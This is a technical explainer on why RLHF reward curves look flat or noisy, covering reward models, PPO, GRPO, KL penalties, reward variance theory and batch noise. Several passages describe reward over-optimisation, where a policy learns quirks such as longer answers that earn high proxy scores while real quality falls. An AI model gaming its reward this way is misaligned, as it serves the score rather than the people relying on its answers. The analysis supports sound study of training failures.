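# Why a language model trained on a weak reward model can seem not to learn: flat and noisy reward curves, over-optimisation and reward collapse

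## How a reward model trains a language model, and what a reward curve shows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. Engineers watch the reward curve, a plot of the average score against training steps, and expect it to climb. In some runs, the curve instead jumps about from one step to the next, and its average after several hundred steps is roughly where it started.

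When a reward curve is flat and noisy, people usually suspect that the reward model is too weak to separate good answers from bad, or that there are too few training prompts. Either can be the cause. But the curve can also look this way when the model is learning well, if the software plots the wrong quantity, and it can look much better when training is going badly wrong. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the algorithm uses a score.

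### From comparisons to a score

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model pretrained on general text and train it on prompts paired with good answers, until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. Developers freeze another copy as the reference model, which preserves the policy's starting point.

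Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. So the next stage collects comparisons: annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. The reward model that learns from these choices is typically a language model whose final output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. Its training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, in which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

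P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. A gap of 0 between the scores of two answers means that each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the answer the annotator chose and b is the other. Training lowers the average loss by widening the gaps that agree with the annotators and narrowing or reversing those that do not.

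The loss contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, a limit that Liu and colleagues stress. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a calculation that scores 1. This helps explain why reward curves jump.

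The score is also only a proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, which is what the developers care about. The gold reward is human judgement or, in many experiments, a stronger reward model used in place of human judges. The proxy and gold rewards can disagree even on ordinary prompts. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, looked at the test pairs on which their reward model disagreed most with the annotators. One prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. The annotators preferred an answer that asked for more information, but the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that confidently and inaccurately described the dish as a kind of porridge.

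### From a score to an update

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes an answer to each by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and the reward model scores the finished answers. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model:

total reward = score − η × KL distance

The KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the policy's own answers. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At a distance of 5 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 150 (e^5) times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The weight η sets the penalty per nat. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: it discourages the policy from settling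 too early on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

A total reward of 1.4 means little until there is something to compare it with. PPO gets its comparison from a critic, a further network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the difference between what happened and what the critic expected. If the critic expected 1.0 and the answer earned 1.4, the advantage is +0.4, and the update makes the tokens of that answer more probable; at −0.4 it makes them less probable. In symbols, each token contributes

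advantage × gradient of log π(token | text so far)

where π is the probability that the policy assigns. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, shows why subtracting an expectation is legitimate: any baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far leaves the average update unchanged, while it can greatly reduce the noise. In practice PPO blends two ways of estimating the advantage. One leans on the critic's predictions a token or so ahead and inherits the critic's errors; the other waits for the rewards that actually arrive and inherits their randomness. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, fixes the mixture. The critic itself learns during the run, by reducing the squared error of its predictions, so early advantages may rest on poor guesses.

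PPO then limits the size of the step. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote the batch. The algorithm maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

with A the advantage and ε a small number. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the update can raise the probability, but once it passes 0.12 that token no longer pulls on the policy. If the advantage is negative, the pull ends below 0.08. Where the policy has moved the wrong way, the minimum leaves the gradient intact, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake. Lambert puts common practice at one to four such gradient steps per batch, after which the policy writes fresh answers.

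The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how far the policy moves. The clip measures movement from the policy that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty measures movement from the policy at the start of training. Small changes that stay within the clip at every step can still add up to a large change from the starting policy.

Two newer algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drop the critic, which saves considerable memory because the critic is often about as large as the policy. Both sample several answers to the same prompt. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average of the others, while GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clip. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO as previously dominant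 and reports that recent work favours critic-free methods, especially GRPO. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats both PPO and GRPO as widely used choices for reasoning models, and Liu and colleagues consider PPO an important baseline in open-source RLHF.

### What the plotted line contains

Training software may log several different quantities as "reward". The most basic difference is whether the quantity is the raw score or the score minus the KL penalty. According to Lambert, many PPO and RLOO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while many GRPO implementations put it in a separate term of the loss. Two runs with similar policies can therefore log rather different "rewards".

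Subtracting the penalty can make the curve fall even when the average score rises. Suppose that training has raised the average score by 0.1, the penalty weight is 0.05 and the policy has moved 5 nats from its start. The penalty is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the plotted value has changed by 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15.

A lasting fall of this kind shows that training has failed to maximise score minus penalty. The KL distance is zero at the first step, so the starting policy incurs no penalty. An algorithm that really maximised score minus penalty could never finish below its starting level on its training prompts, because leaving the policy unchanged would have given a better result. If the penalised curve settles at −0.15, noise in the updates or some failure of the optimisation has moved the policy to a point where the penalty exceeds any gain in score.

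Some implementations also normalise scores, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, to keep the updates steady. Zheng and colleagues tested this among other ways of stabilising PPO. If the mean is that of the current batch, the normalised scores average to zero at every step, or very nearly zero if the software also clips extreme values. A plot of their average is therefore flat whatever the policy learns. A plot of the average of GRPO's group-relative advantages is flat for the same reason.

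The choice of prompts also makes the reward curve noisy. Most reward curves show the average score over the current training batch, and each batch holds different prompts. The comparisons used to train the reward model don't fix the level of the scores from one prompt to another, so a batch with many prompts that typically score high raises the curve, and the next batch may lower it, even if the policy hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues sampled in batches of 128. If scores vary across prompts and answers with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 128 scores has a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two successive batches has a standard error of about 0.12. A real gain of 0.1, spread over the whole run, is smaller than the ordinary jump from one step to the next. Lambert adds that answers cut off mid-sentence by the length limit can also receive unpredictable scores,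 because they look unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Scoring the policy on a fixed set of evaluation prompts removes the noise that comes from changing prompts. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), the researchers scored the policy's answers to one standard evaluation set every 500 PPO steps, using both the proxy reward and a gold reward model. Sampling the answers still adds some noise, but averaging over several answers per prompt reduces it.

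### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also improve answers without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged model writes n answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This too shifts the distribution of answers away from the reference model, and the KL distance has a simple formula:

KL distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL distance for best-of-n sampling can be derived from u, the fraction of the model's answers to a prompt that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, the density of u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL distance is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.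 This assumes that no two answers have the same score; if some do, the true distance is smaller.

The distance grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats for n = 4 to 1.8 for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and about 5 for n = 400. The last figure can be used to check the example above. If the scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 400 lies about three standard deviations above the average. A policy that moved the same 5 nats and gained only 0.1 either had answers whose scores hardly differed or changed mostly in ways that didn't affect the score. This check is only rough, because PPO may gain less than best-of-n sampling over the same distance.

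### Four outcomes behind one complaint

"The reward is not going up" can describe four situations. You can tell them apart by measuring the KL distance, the raw score on fixed prompts, and the gold reward.

| What is happening | KL distance | Raw score on fixed prompts | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is not moving | Near zero | Flat | Unchanged |
| The policy moves, but the score does not rise | Grows | Flat or wandering | May go either way |
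| The score rises, but noise hides it | Grows | Rises | Often rises |
| The score rises and quality falls | Grows | Rises | Falls |

A policy may barely change because the learning rate is too low or the penalty is too heavy. A weak reward model can have the same effect. When the policy's different answers to a prompt all score about the same (low reward variance), the useful part of the advantages shrinks, and so does the update.

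If the policy changes but its score doesn't rise, the updates are probably large enough but badly aimed. An inaccurate critic is one possible cause, as *PS-PPO* (2026) notes that updates in methods with a critic can be sensitive to its accuracy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes failures with a different cause, in models trained on reasoning problems with a program checking the answers instead of a reward model. In some of the earlier PPO runs, the randomness of the policy's choices collapsed towards zero, while in others it drifted upwards and never settled. The paper attributes both failures to how the update was set up, with 2 to 16 steps on each batch, and rules out the critic.

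If noise hides a real rise in reward, nothing is wrong with the training. Smoothing the curve or testing the model on a fixed evaluation set will make the rise visible.

Strictly, over-optimisation means that the score rises while quality falls, because training has passed the point beyond which a higher proxy reward goes with a lower gold reward. Zheng and colleagues saw this in a plain PPO run. The training loss converged steadily and the scores climbed, but neither human judges nor GPT-4, an OpenAI model used as a second judge, found a matching improvement in the answers. The policy had found patterns that earned abnormally high scores, and its answers had grown uniformly longer. Since over-optimisation involves a rising proxy reward, a flat curve is not by itself a sign of it. However, if the curve shows the score after the KL penalty has been subtracted, the raw score may be rising as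 fast as the penalty, and the gold reward must be measured to find out how that rise affects the answers.

### Three meanings of "reward collapse"

People often say that the reward "collapsed" in a failed run, which can mean three unrelated things. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term for a defect that arises in the reward model before the policy starts training. Late in the reward model's training on ranked answers, its scores had the same distribution for every prompt, even though short stories can vary in quality much more finely than answers to a simple factual question.

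Engineers also use "reward collapse" to mean a sudden fall in the reward curve during the policy's training. One cause is an update so large that it ruins the policy. Zheng and colleagues call this "falling off the cliff", and PPO's clip is designed to prevent it.

"Reward collapse" can also mean that the policy's answers shrink to a single pattern. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this distribution collapse and derives it from the objective. If training maximises only the score, the best possible policy gives all its probability to the one highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect. Liu and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the best policy instead weights each of the reference model's answers by an exponential of its score, so no answer disappears altogether. In practice, a policy can still narrow badly, as the one with the long, uniform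 answers did, and the reward curve may climb the whole time.

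## Theory: why small or uninformative score differences stop learning

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers to a prompt. If all those answers score the same, changing their probabilities cannot change the average score, so the gradient is zero, however bad the answers are. Usually the scores differ a little, and how fast the policy learns depends on how large the differences are and how often it writes the better answers.

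### A policy with two answers

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt. It writes A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and A scores D more than B. The average score is then B's score plus p × D.

A language model computes an unrestricted number, called a logit, for each option, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two options only the difference between the logits matters. If θ is that difference, then p = σ(θ), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so

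gradient of the average score = p(1 − p) × D

For the reward variance, note that A scores (1 − p)D above the average and B scores pD below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives

reward variance = p(1 − p) × D²

| Probability of the better answer | Score gap D | Gradient | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

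With p = 0.5 and D = 0.1, the reward model barely separates the answers, and the gradient is a tenth of what it would be with D = 1. With p = 0.01 and D = 1, the reward model separates them clearly, but the policy writes the better one only once in a hundred attempts, and the gradient is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5. Low reward variance can therefore occur because the policy rarely produces good answers, even if the reward model scores them clearly higher.

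These gradients determine how long training takes. If the policy follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, we can measure training in units of the time in which a gradient of 1 would move θ by 1. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 takes about 13 units with D = 1 and about 133 with D = 0.1. With D = 1, going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes 108 units, nearly half of which pass before p reaches 0.02. The average score has risen by only 0.01 at that point, so anyone who stopped the run there would probably call the curve flat.

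Supervised fine-tuning on answer A, by contrast, has a gradient of 1 − p, which is largest when A is rare. It raises the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.5 in under 6 units.

A KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move, however long it trains. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(D/η), where D is the score gap and η is the penalty weight. If η is 0.05 and the policy starts at even odds, a gap of 0.1 allows p to reach 0.88. A gap of 0.01 allows only 0.55, which raises the average score by 0.0005. A run like this can look stalled even though it has already reached the best policy for its objective.

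### From two answers to a language model

A real policy chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, but the same link holds. The gradient of the average score for a prompt is the average, over the policy's answers, of

(score − average score) × gradient of log π(answer)

The average size of the bracket is at most the standard deviation of the scores, and the network's structure limits the size of the other factor. So the gradient approaches zero as the standard deviation does.

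Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for scores between −1 and 1:

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the scores)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly a small change in the network's parameters can affect its logits. The power of two-thirds makes this upper bound looser than the direct argument above requires, since a standard deviation 1,000 times smaller makes the bound only 100 times smaller. But the bound still falls to zero with the standard deviation, whatever the average score is. The policy therefore learns nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same score, whether the answers are all terrible or all excellent. A large spread of scores allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

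The same paper extends the result to PPO. PPO's gradient differs from the plain gradient by at most an amount proportional to how far the policy has moved since it generated the current batch. That distance is zero at the start of each batch, so the same ceiling applies then. The analysis assumes that PPO uses the exact average score for each prompt as its baseline and does not rescale the advantages. Real implementations often estimate the baseline and rescale the advantages.

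Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect matters in practice by running PPO on seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the starting model's answers to many prompts all got nearly identical, low scores. The model was often continuing the input text instead of doing the task. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, PPO tended to change a prompt's average score more when the starting model's answers had a wider spread of scores. The correlation between initial spread and the size of the change was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

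This pattern also appeared when the gradient was computed exactly, so poor gradient estimates from a policy that never sampled a good answer cannot be the only explanation. The researchers used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to make the exact computation feasible. They first trained a network to spread its probability evenly over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. When the rewarded label was not among the original ones, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in any reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached one quickly.

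Neither a higher learning rate nor Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales updates automatically, solves this problem. Both act on the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little spread in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. On NarrativeQA, the average training reward was 0.101 with the default settings and between 0.012 and 0.053 with learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher. A round of supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. Razin and colleagues still got 96 per cent of that reward with 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the supervised steps.

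These experiments used task metrics and classifiers, not reward models trained on human feedback, and the models were small by current standards. The argument about Adam also depends on at least some prompts having enough spread in their scores. If none do, Adam can enlarge the whole update, including its noise.

### How long a fixed gain takes

A small gradient at the start does not settle how long training will take, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out. Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum time for the average score on any prompt to rise by a fixed amount:

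time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is measured on the starting policy. The factor C depends on the size of the gain, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the logits are to the parameters.

The proof starts from the 2023 bound on the gradient and shows that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow rapidly. The parameters therefore stay close to their starting values, and the probabilities of the answers hardly change. This means that no average over the answers can change much either, which is why the theorem covers the gold reward as well as the proxy reward.

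The cube root makes the bound rather weak, since cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only by a factor of 10. In the two-answer example, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.1 cuts the variance by a factor of 100. This raises the theorem's minimum by a factor of 4.6, but the true time by a factor of 10. C also has the square of the maximum answer length in its denominator, so the guaranteed minimum may be tiny for long answers. The theorem shows the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to forecast the number of steps in a real run.

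The theory also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers, and errors in those estimates can move the parameters even when the true gradient is close to zero, so the KL distance can grow while the score stays flat. The logits could also, in principle, become more sensitive during training and make up for low reward variance. Razin and colleagues accept this possibility, but in their runs the initial reward variance correlated closely with how fast the proxy reward rose.

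### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy writes three competent answers of different quality and almost never writes gibberish. A reward model that scores the three answers at 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, from best to worst, and gibberish at −1 has ranked everything correctly. But nearly all of its score range separates competent answers from gibberish, so the answers this policy usually writes differ in score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

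Multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen those gaps and, with exact gradients, speed up learning. But this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, and it also multiplies the reward model's mistakes by 100. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing the variance they produce.

Their Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward, while another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can produce the same gain quickly. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above the rest, which it puts in the wrong order. Training moves the policy towards the excellent answer in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that answer's starting probability, and the ranking errors among the other answers have little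 effect.

This result holds for a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every possible answer, so nothing it learns about one answer carries over to another. In a neural network, raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of similar ones, so a reward model that is wrong about nearly everything might do much more damage than the theorem implies.

The theorem describes what can happen, and the paper stresses that it does not imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models produce fast learning and others slow learning. A less accurate model's advantage may also be temporary, because prolonged training on its errors can eventually lower the gold reward. The theory of these errors is still developing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes harmful ranking mistakes from harmless ones, but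 even its improved measures of accuracy predict gains in gold reward only weakly.

Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, picks the highest-scoring answer no matter how small its lead, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A reward model can therefore do well in a best-of-n test even if a policy trained on it improves very slowly.

The best reward model for training also depends on the policy. For example, a mathematical result might have two good proofs, one algebraic and one geometric. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic proof, and another only to the geometric proof. A policy that often writes the algebraic proof and almost never the geometric one will learn quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habits. Theorem 3 proves a precise version of this, again for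 tabular policies, even when both policies start with the same average gold reward. A leaderboard that tests reward models on other systems' answers therefore cannot show which one will suit a particular policy. A reward model that suits a policy at the start may also become less suitable, because training changes the answers it has to separate.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and groups with no spread

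In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the spread can vanish completely. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the probability that all G answers in a GRPO group score alike is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, set out. With p = 0.05 and G = 8, this comes to about 0.66. Two-thirds of such groups have zero advantages throughout, and the computing time spent writing their answers produces no reward gradient at all. Doubling the group to 16 answers lowers the figure to 0.44. At p = 0.5 it is below 1 per cent even with 8 answers.

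The formula gives the same result for p = 0.95, so a model that solves nearly all its problems learns as little from them as one that fails nearly all of them. The reward curve is flat in both cases, near 1 for the first model and near 0 for the second.

Several methods try to avoid this waste. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups of answers that all have the same score (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Mahrooghi and colleagues instead trained a small second network to predict which problems would produce widely spread scores, and chose those problems before generating any answers. On a large set of mathematics problems, five models trained this way matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28 to 64 per cent fewer steps.

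*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also considers creating a spread in scores artificially, by adding made-up answers with a score of zero to a group in which every real answer is correct. With eight correct answers and eight made-up ones, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.97, and with eighty made-up ones it would get 3.1. But all eight correct answers have the same advantage, so the policy still learns nothing about which of them is better. The paper finds that larger advantages do not improve performance.

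A learned reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. When a checking program would score a group of answers equally, the reward model gives them slightly different scores, and the effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses those differences.

### Whether rescaling the advantages helps

The theorems above concern the gradient of the raw score, whereas GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, and many PPO implementations divide by the standard deviation of the batch. This division should make small score differences large enough to learn from.

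GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does restore the size of small score differences. Suppose seven of eight answers score the same and one scores higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the higher answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. Apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, these values are the same whether the lead was 1 or 0.001. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher, not on the size of the gap.

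Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when successes on checkable problems are rare. If p is the probability of success, the gradient averaged over many groups is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to the square root of p(1 − p) with it. A problem with p = 0.05 then has 44 per cent of the weight of one with p = 0.5, instead of 19 per cent.

Dividing scores by their standard deviation causes trouble when the scores contain errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the true quality of the answer plus an error. Suppose that on one prompt the true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Quality then accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance in the scores. The division enlarges quality and error by the same factor, so this share stays the same.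 But it also increases the prompt's weight in the batch, so that the prompt counts as much as one on which quality has a standard deviation of 1 and accounts for 99 per cent of the variance.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, explains this in terms of the gradient. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, the minimum noise in that prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to its reward variance, other things being equal. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this problem because prompts with small reward gaps keep small advantages, but it doesn't help when all the gaps in the batch are small.

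A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so "error" here means quirks in how it responds to wording. Quirks with no common pattern push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out, so the curve stays flat and noisy. But the policy can learn a consistent quirk, such as a slight preference for long answers, so rescaling may turn a stalled run into an over-optimised one.

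Researchers disagree about whether to divide at all. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that dividing evens out the size of the advantages, lowers the variance of the gradient and steadies training. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it biases the objective without improving results. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the source of the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing the division improved performance when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. The argument for dividing is therefore weakest when the reward model is weak, because its rewards are noisy.

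PPO has a further difficulty because its advantages depend on the critic's predictions, which are subtracted from the scores. A good critic predicts a different score for each prompt, so the advantages mostly reflect differences between answers. But if a poor critic predicts roughly the same score for every prompt, the advantages also include differences between prompts, which can be far larger.

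Suppose that the scores of different answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the average scores of different prompts have a standard deviation of 1. If the critic makes the same prediction for every prompt, the variance of the advantages is

0.1² + 1² = 0.01 + 1 = 1.01

Only about 1 per cent of the variance in the advantages comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, which are the only differences the policy can learn from. The rest raises the probability of every answer to a high-scoring prompt and lowers the probability of every answer to a low-scoring one. These effects would cancel out over an unlimited number of samples, but they don't in a finite batch, so training would need roughly 100 times as many answers to estimate the gradient as precisely as it could with a perfect critic. Dividing all the advantages by the batch's standard deviation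 doesn't change the 1 per cent share.

Comparing several answers to the same prompt removes most of this noise. With eight answers per prompt, RLOO's baseline, the average of the other seven scores, has an error variance of 0.01/7, or about 0.0014. The variance of the advantages falls from 1.01 to 0.0114, and differences between answers account for 88 per cent of what remains. Zeng and colleagues mix the prompt's average with the batch average, which helps most when there are few answers per prompt and the prompts have similar averages. In this example, the prompts' averages differ so much that the best mixture would rely almost entirely on the prompt's own average.

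None of these baselines can remove error from the scores. If 96 per cent of the variation in scores among responses to the same prompt is error, even a perfect critic will leave that error in the policy update.

### A reward model that gives every prompt the same scores

A reward model's scores can also vary widely but carry little information. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces one such failure to the way a reward model learns from rankings.

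Suppose that annotators rank three answers to each prompt from best to worst, and that the reward model's scores must lie between 0 and 1. Training maximises the sum of log σ(gap) over the three pairs, where each gap is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. Raising the best answer's score widens both of its gaps, so it goes to 1. By the same reasoning, the worst answer's score goes to 0. If the middle answer scores m, its position depends on

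log σ(1 − m) + log σ(m)

The function log σ rises more slowly as the gap grows, so two equal gaps give a higher total than one large and one small. With the top score at 1 and the bottom score at 0, the best middle score m is therefore exactly 0.5. The total is −0.95 there, compared with −0.99 at m = 0.9.

This calculation does not depend on the prompt. Suppose a factual question has two correct answers that differ slightly in wording, and one wrong answer. Sensible scores might be 1, 0.95 and 0. If the prompt instead asks for a short story, and the three attempts are good, middling and poor, sensible scores might be about 1, 0.5 and 0. But in both cases the training data only rank the responses first, second and third, so a network flexible enough to fit every prompt separately will give both sets of responses the same three scores.

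The root of the problem is that a single ranking records which answer is better but not by how much, so a narrow preference looks the same as an overwhelming one. Repeated votes on the same pair would show some of this difference. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, the score gap that best fits their votes under the Bradley-Terry model is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

The paper proposes making the training objective depend on the prompt by replacing log σ with different functions for different kinds of question. For example, if training maximised the plain sum of the score gaps over four ranked answers, the best scores would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, which suits a factual question with two right answers and two wrong ones. An objective that favours evenly spaced scores suits a creative task better. In the paper's experiments, prompt-dependent objectives substantially reduced the collapse.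 However, someone must decide in advance how the scores for each prompt should be spread, and the experiments tested the distribution of the reward model's scores, not whether a policy trained on them would learn better.

Stopping the reward model's training early is a simpler precaution, because the argument applies only once the model has fitted each prompt's ranking almost perfectly.

Unlike low reward variance, this kind of collapse does not explain a flat reward curve. If the policy produces the answers scored 1, 0.5 and 0 equally often, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.41 on every prompt, which is enough for a large gradient. The policy can therefore learn, and its score can rise. But on the factual question, training will push the policy towards one correct wording over another as strongly as it pushes it towards a good story over a middling one. Measuring the reward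 variance would not reveal this problem.

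## How the number of prompts affects the curve and the policy

The number of prompts, another commonly suspected cause of a flat and noisy reward curve, affects the noise through how many are in each batch. The size of the whole training set determines how often prompts are repeated during training, and so how broadly the policy learns.

### What "the number of prompts" can mean

A statement that a run used 500 prompts may refer to the training set, one batch, or the prompts in the reward model's comparison data. The training set can be far larger than a batch. The runs in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 128 problems, with eight answers to each, so one pass through the set took about 133 steps.

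The number of steps also limits how many prompts a run can use. In 300 steps of 128 prompts, the policy answers 38,400 prompts, counting repeats. If the training set holds 500 prompts, each comes up about 77 times. If it holds a million, more than 96 per cent never come up, and adding another million would change only the mix of prompts the policy answers.

The number of comparisons can be much larger than the number of prompts, because one prompt can supply many comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four ranked answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so 36,000 comparisons could come from 6,000 prompts or from 1,000. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained reward models on labelled solutions to mathematics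 questions. For a given number of solutions, the reward model did better when they came from more questions. More comparison data may make the reward model's scores more accurate, but it does not make the average score of a small batch any steadier.

### The noise in a batch average

Scores vary both from prompt to prompt and between answers to the same prompt. Let T be the standard deviation of the prompts' average scores, and S the standard deviation of the scores of different answers to one prompt. (S² is the reward variance of the previous section, here taken to be the same for every prompt.)

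Suppose that each batch contains n prompts, chosen at random from a very large set, with m answers to each. The average score on one prompt then has variance T² + S²/m, since averaging over answers shrinks only the part that comes from the answers. Averaging over n independent prompts divides everything by n:

variance of the batch average = T²/n + S²/(nm)

The standard error is the square root of this. With T = 1 and S = 0.5, it takes these values:

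| Prompts per batch (n) | Answers per prompt (m) | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.09 |

Suppose training raises the average score by 0.2 over the whole run. With 8 prompts per batch and one answer to each, the difference between two successive batches has a standard error of 0.56, nearly three times the total gain, so the gain is hard to see. With 128 prompts, that standard error falls to 0.14. Comparing only the first and last points could still mislead, but a rise of 0.2 would be fairly clear across a few hundred points.

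Generating more answers to the same few prompts hardly reduces the standard error. Eight answers to each of 8 prompts take as much compute to generate as one answer to each of 64, but the standard error is 0.36 with 8 prompts and 0.14 with 64. Extra answers to the same prompts shrink only the second term of the formula, and here the first term is much larger.

Averaging the reward over many steps can make a gain detectable even when batches are small. Comparing the average of the first 50 steps with the average of the last 50, instead of comparing two single steps, reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.56 to about 0.08, so a gain of 0.2 becomes 2.5 standard errors. This works only if the policy changes little within each window and the batches are roughly independent.

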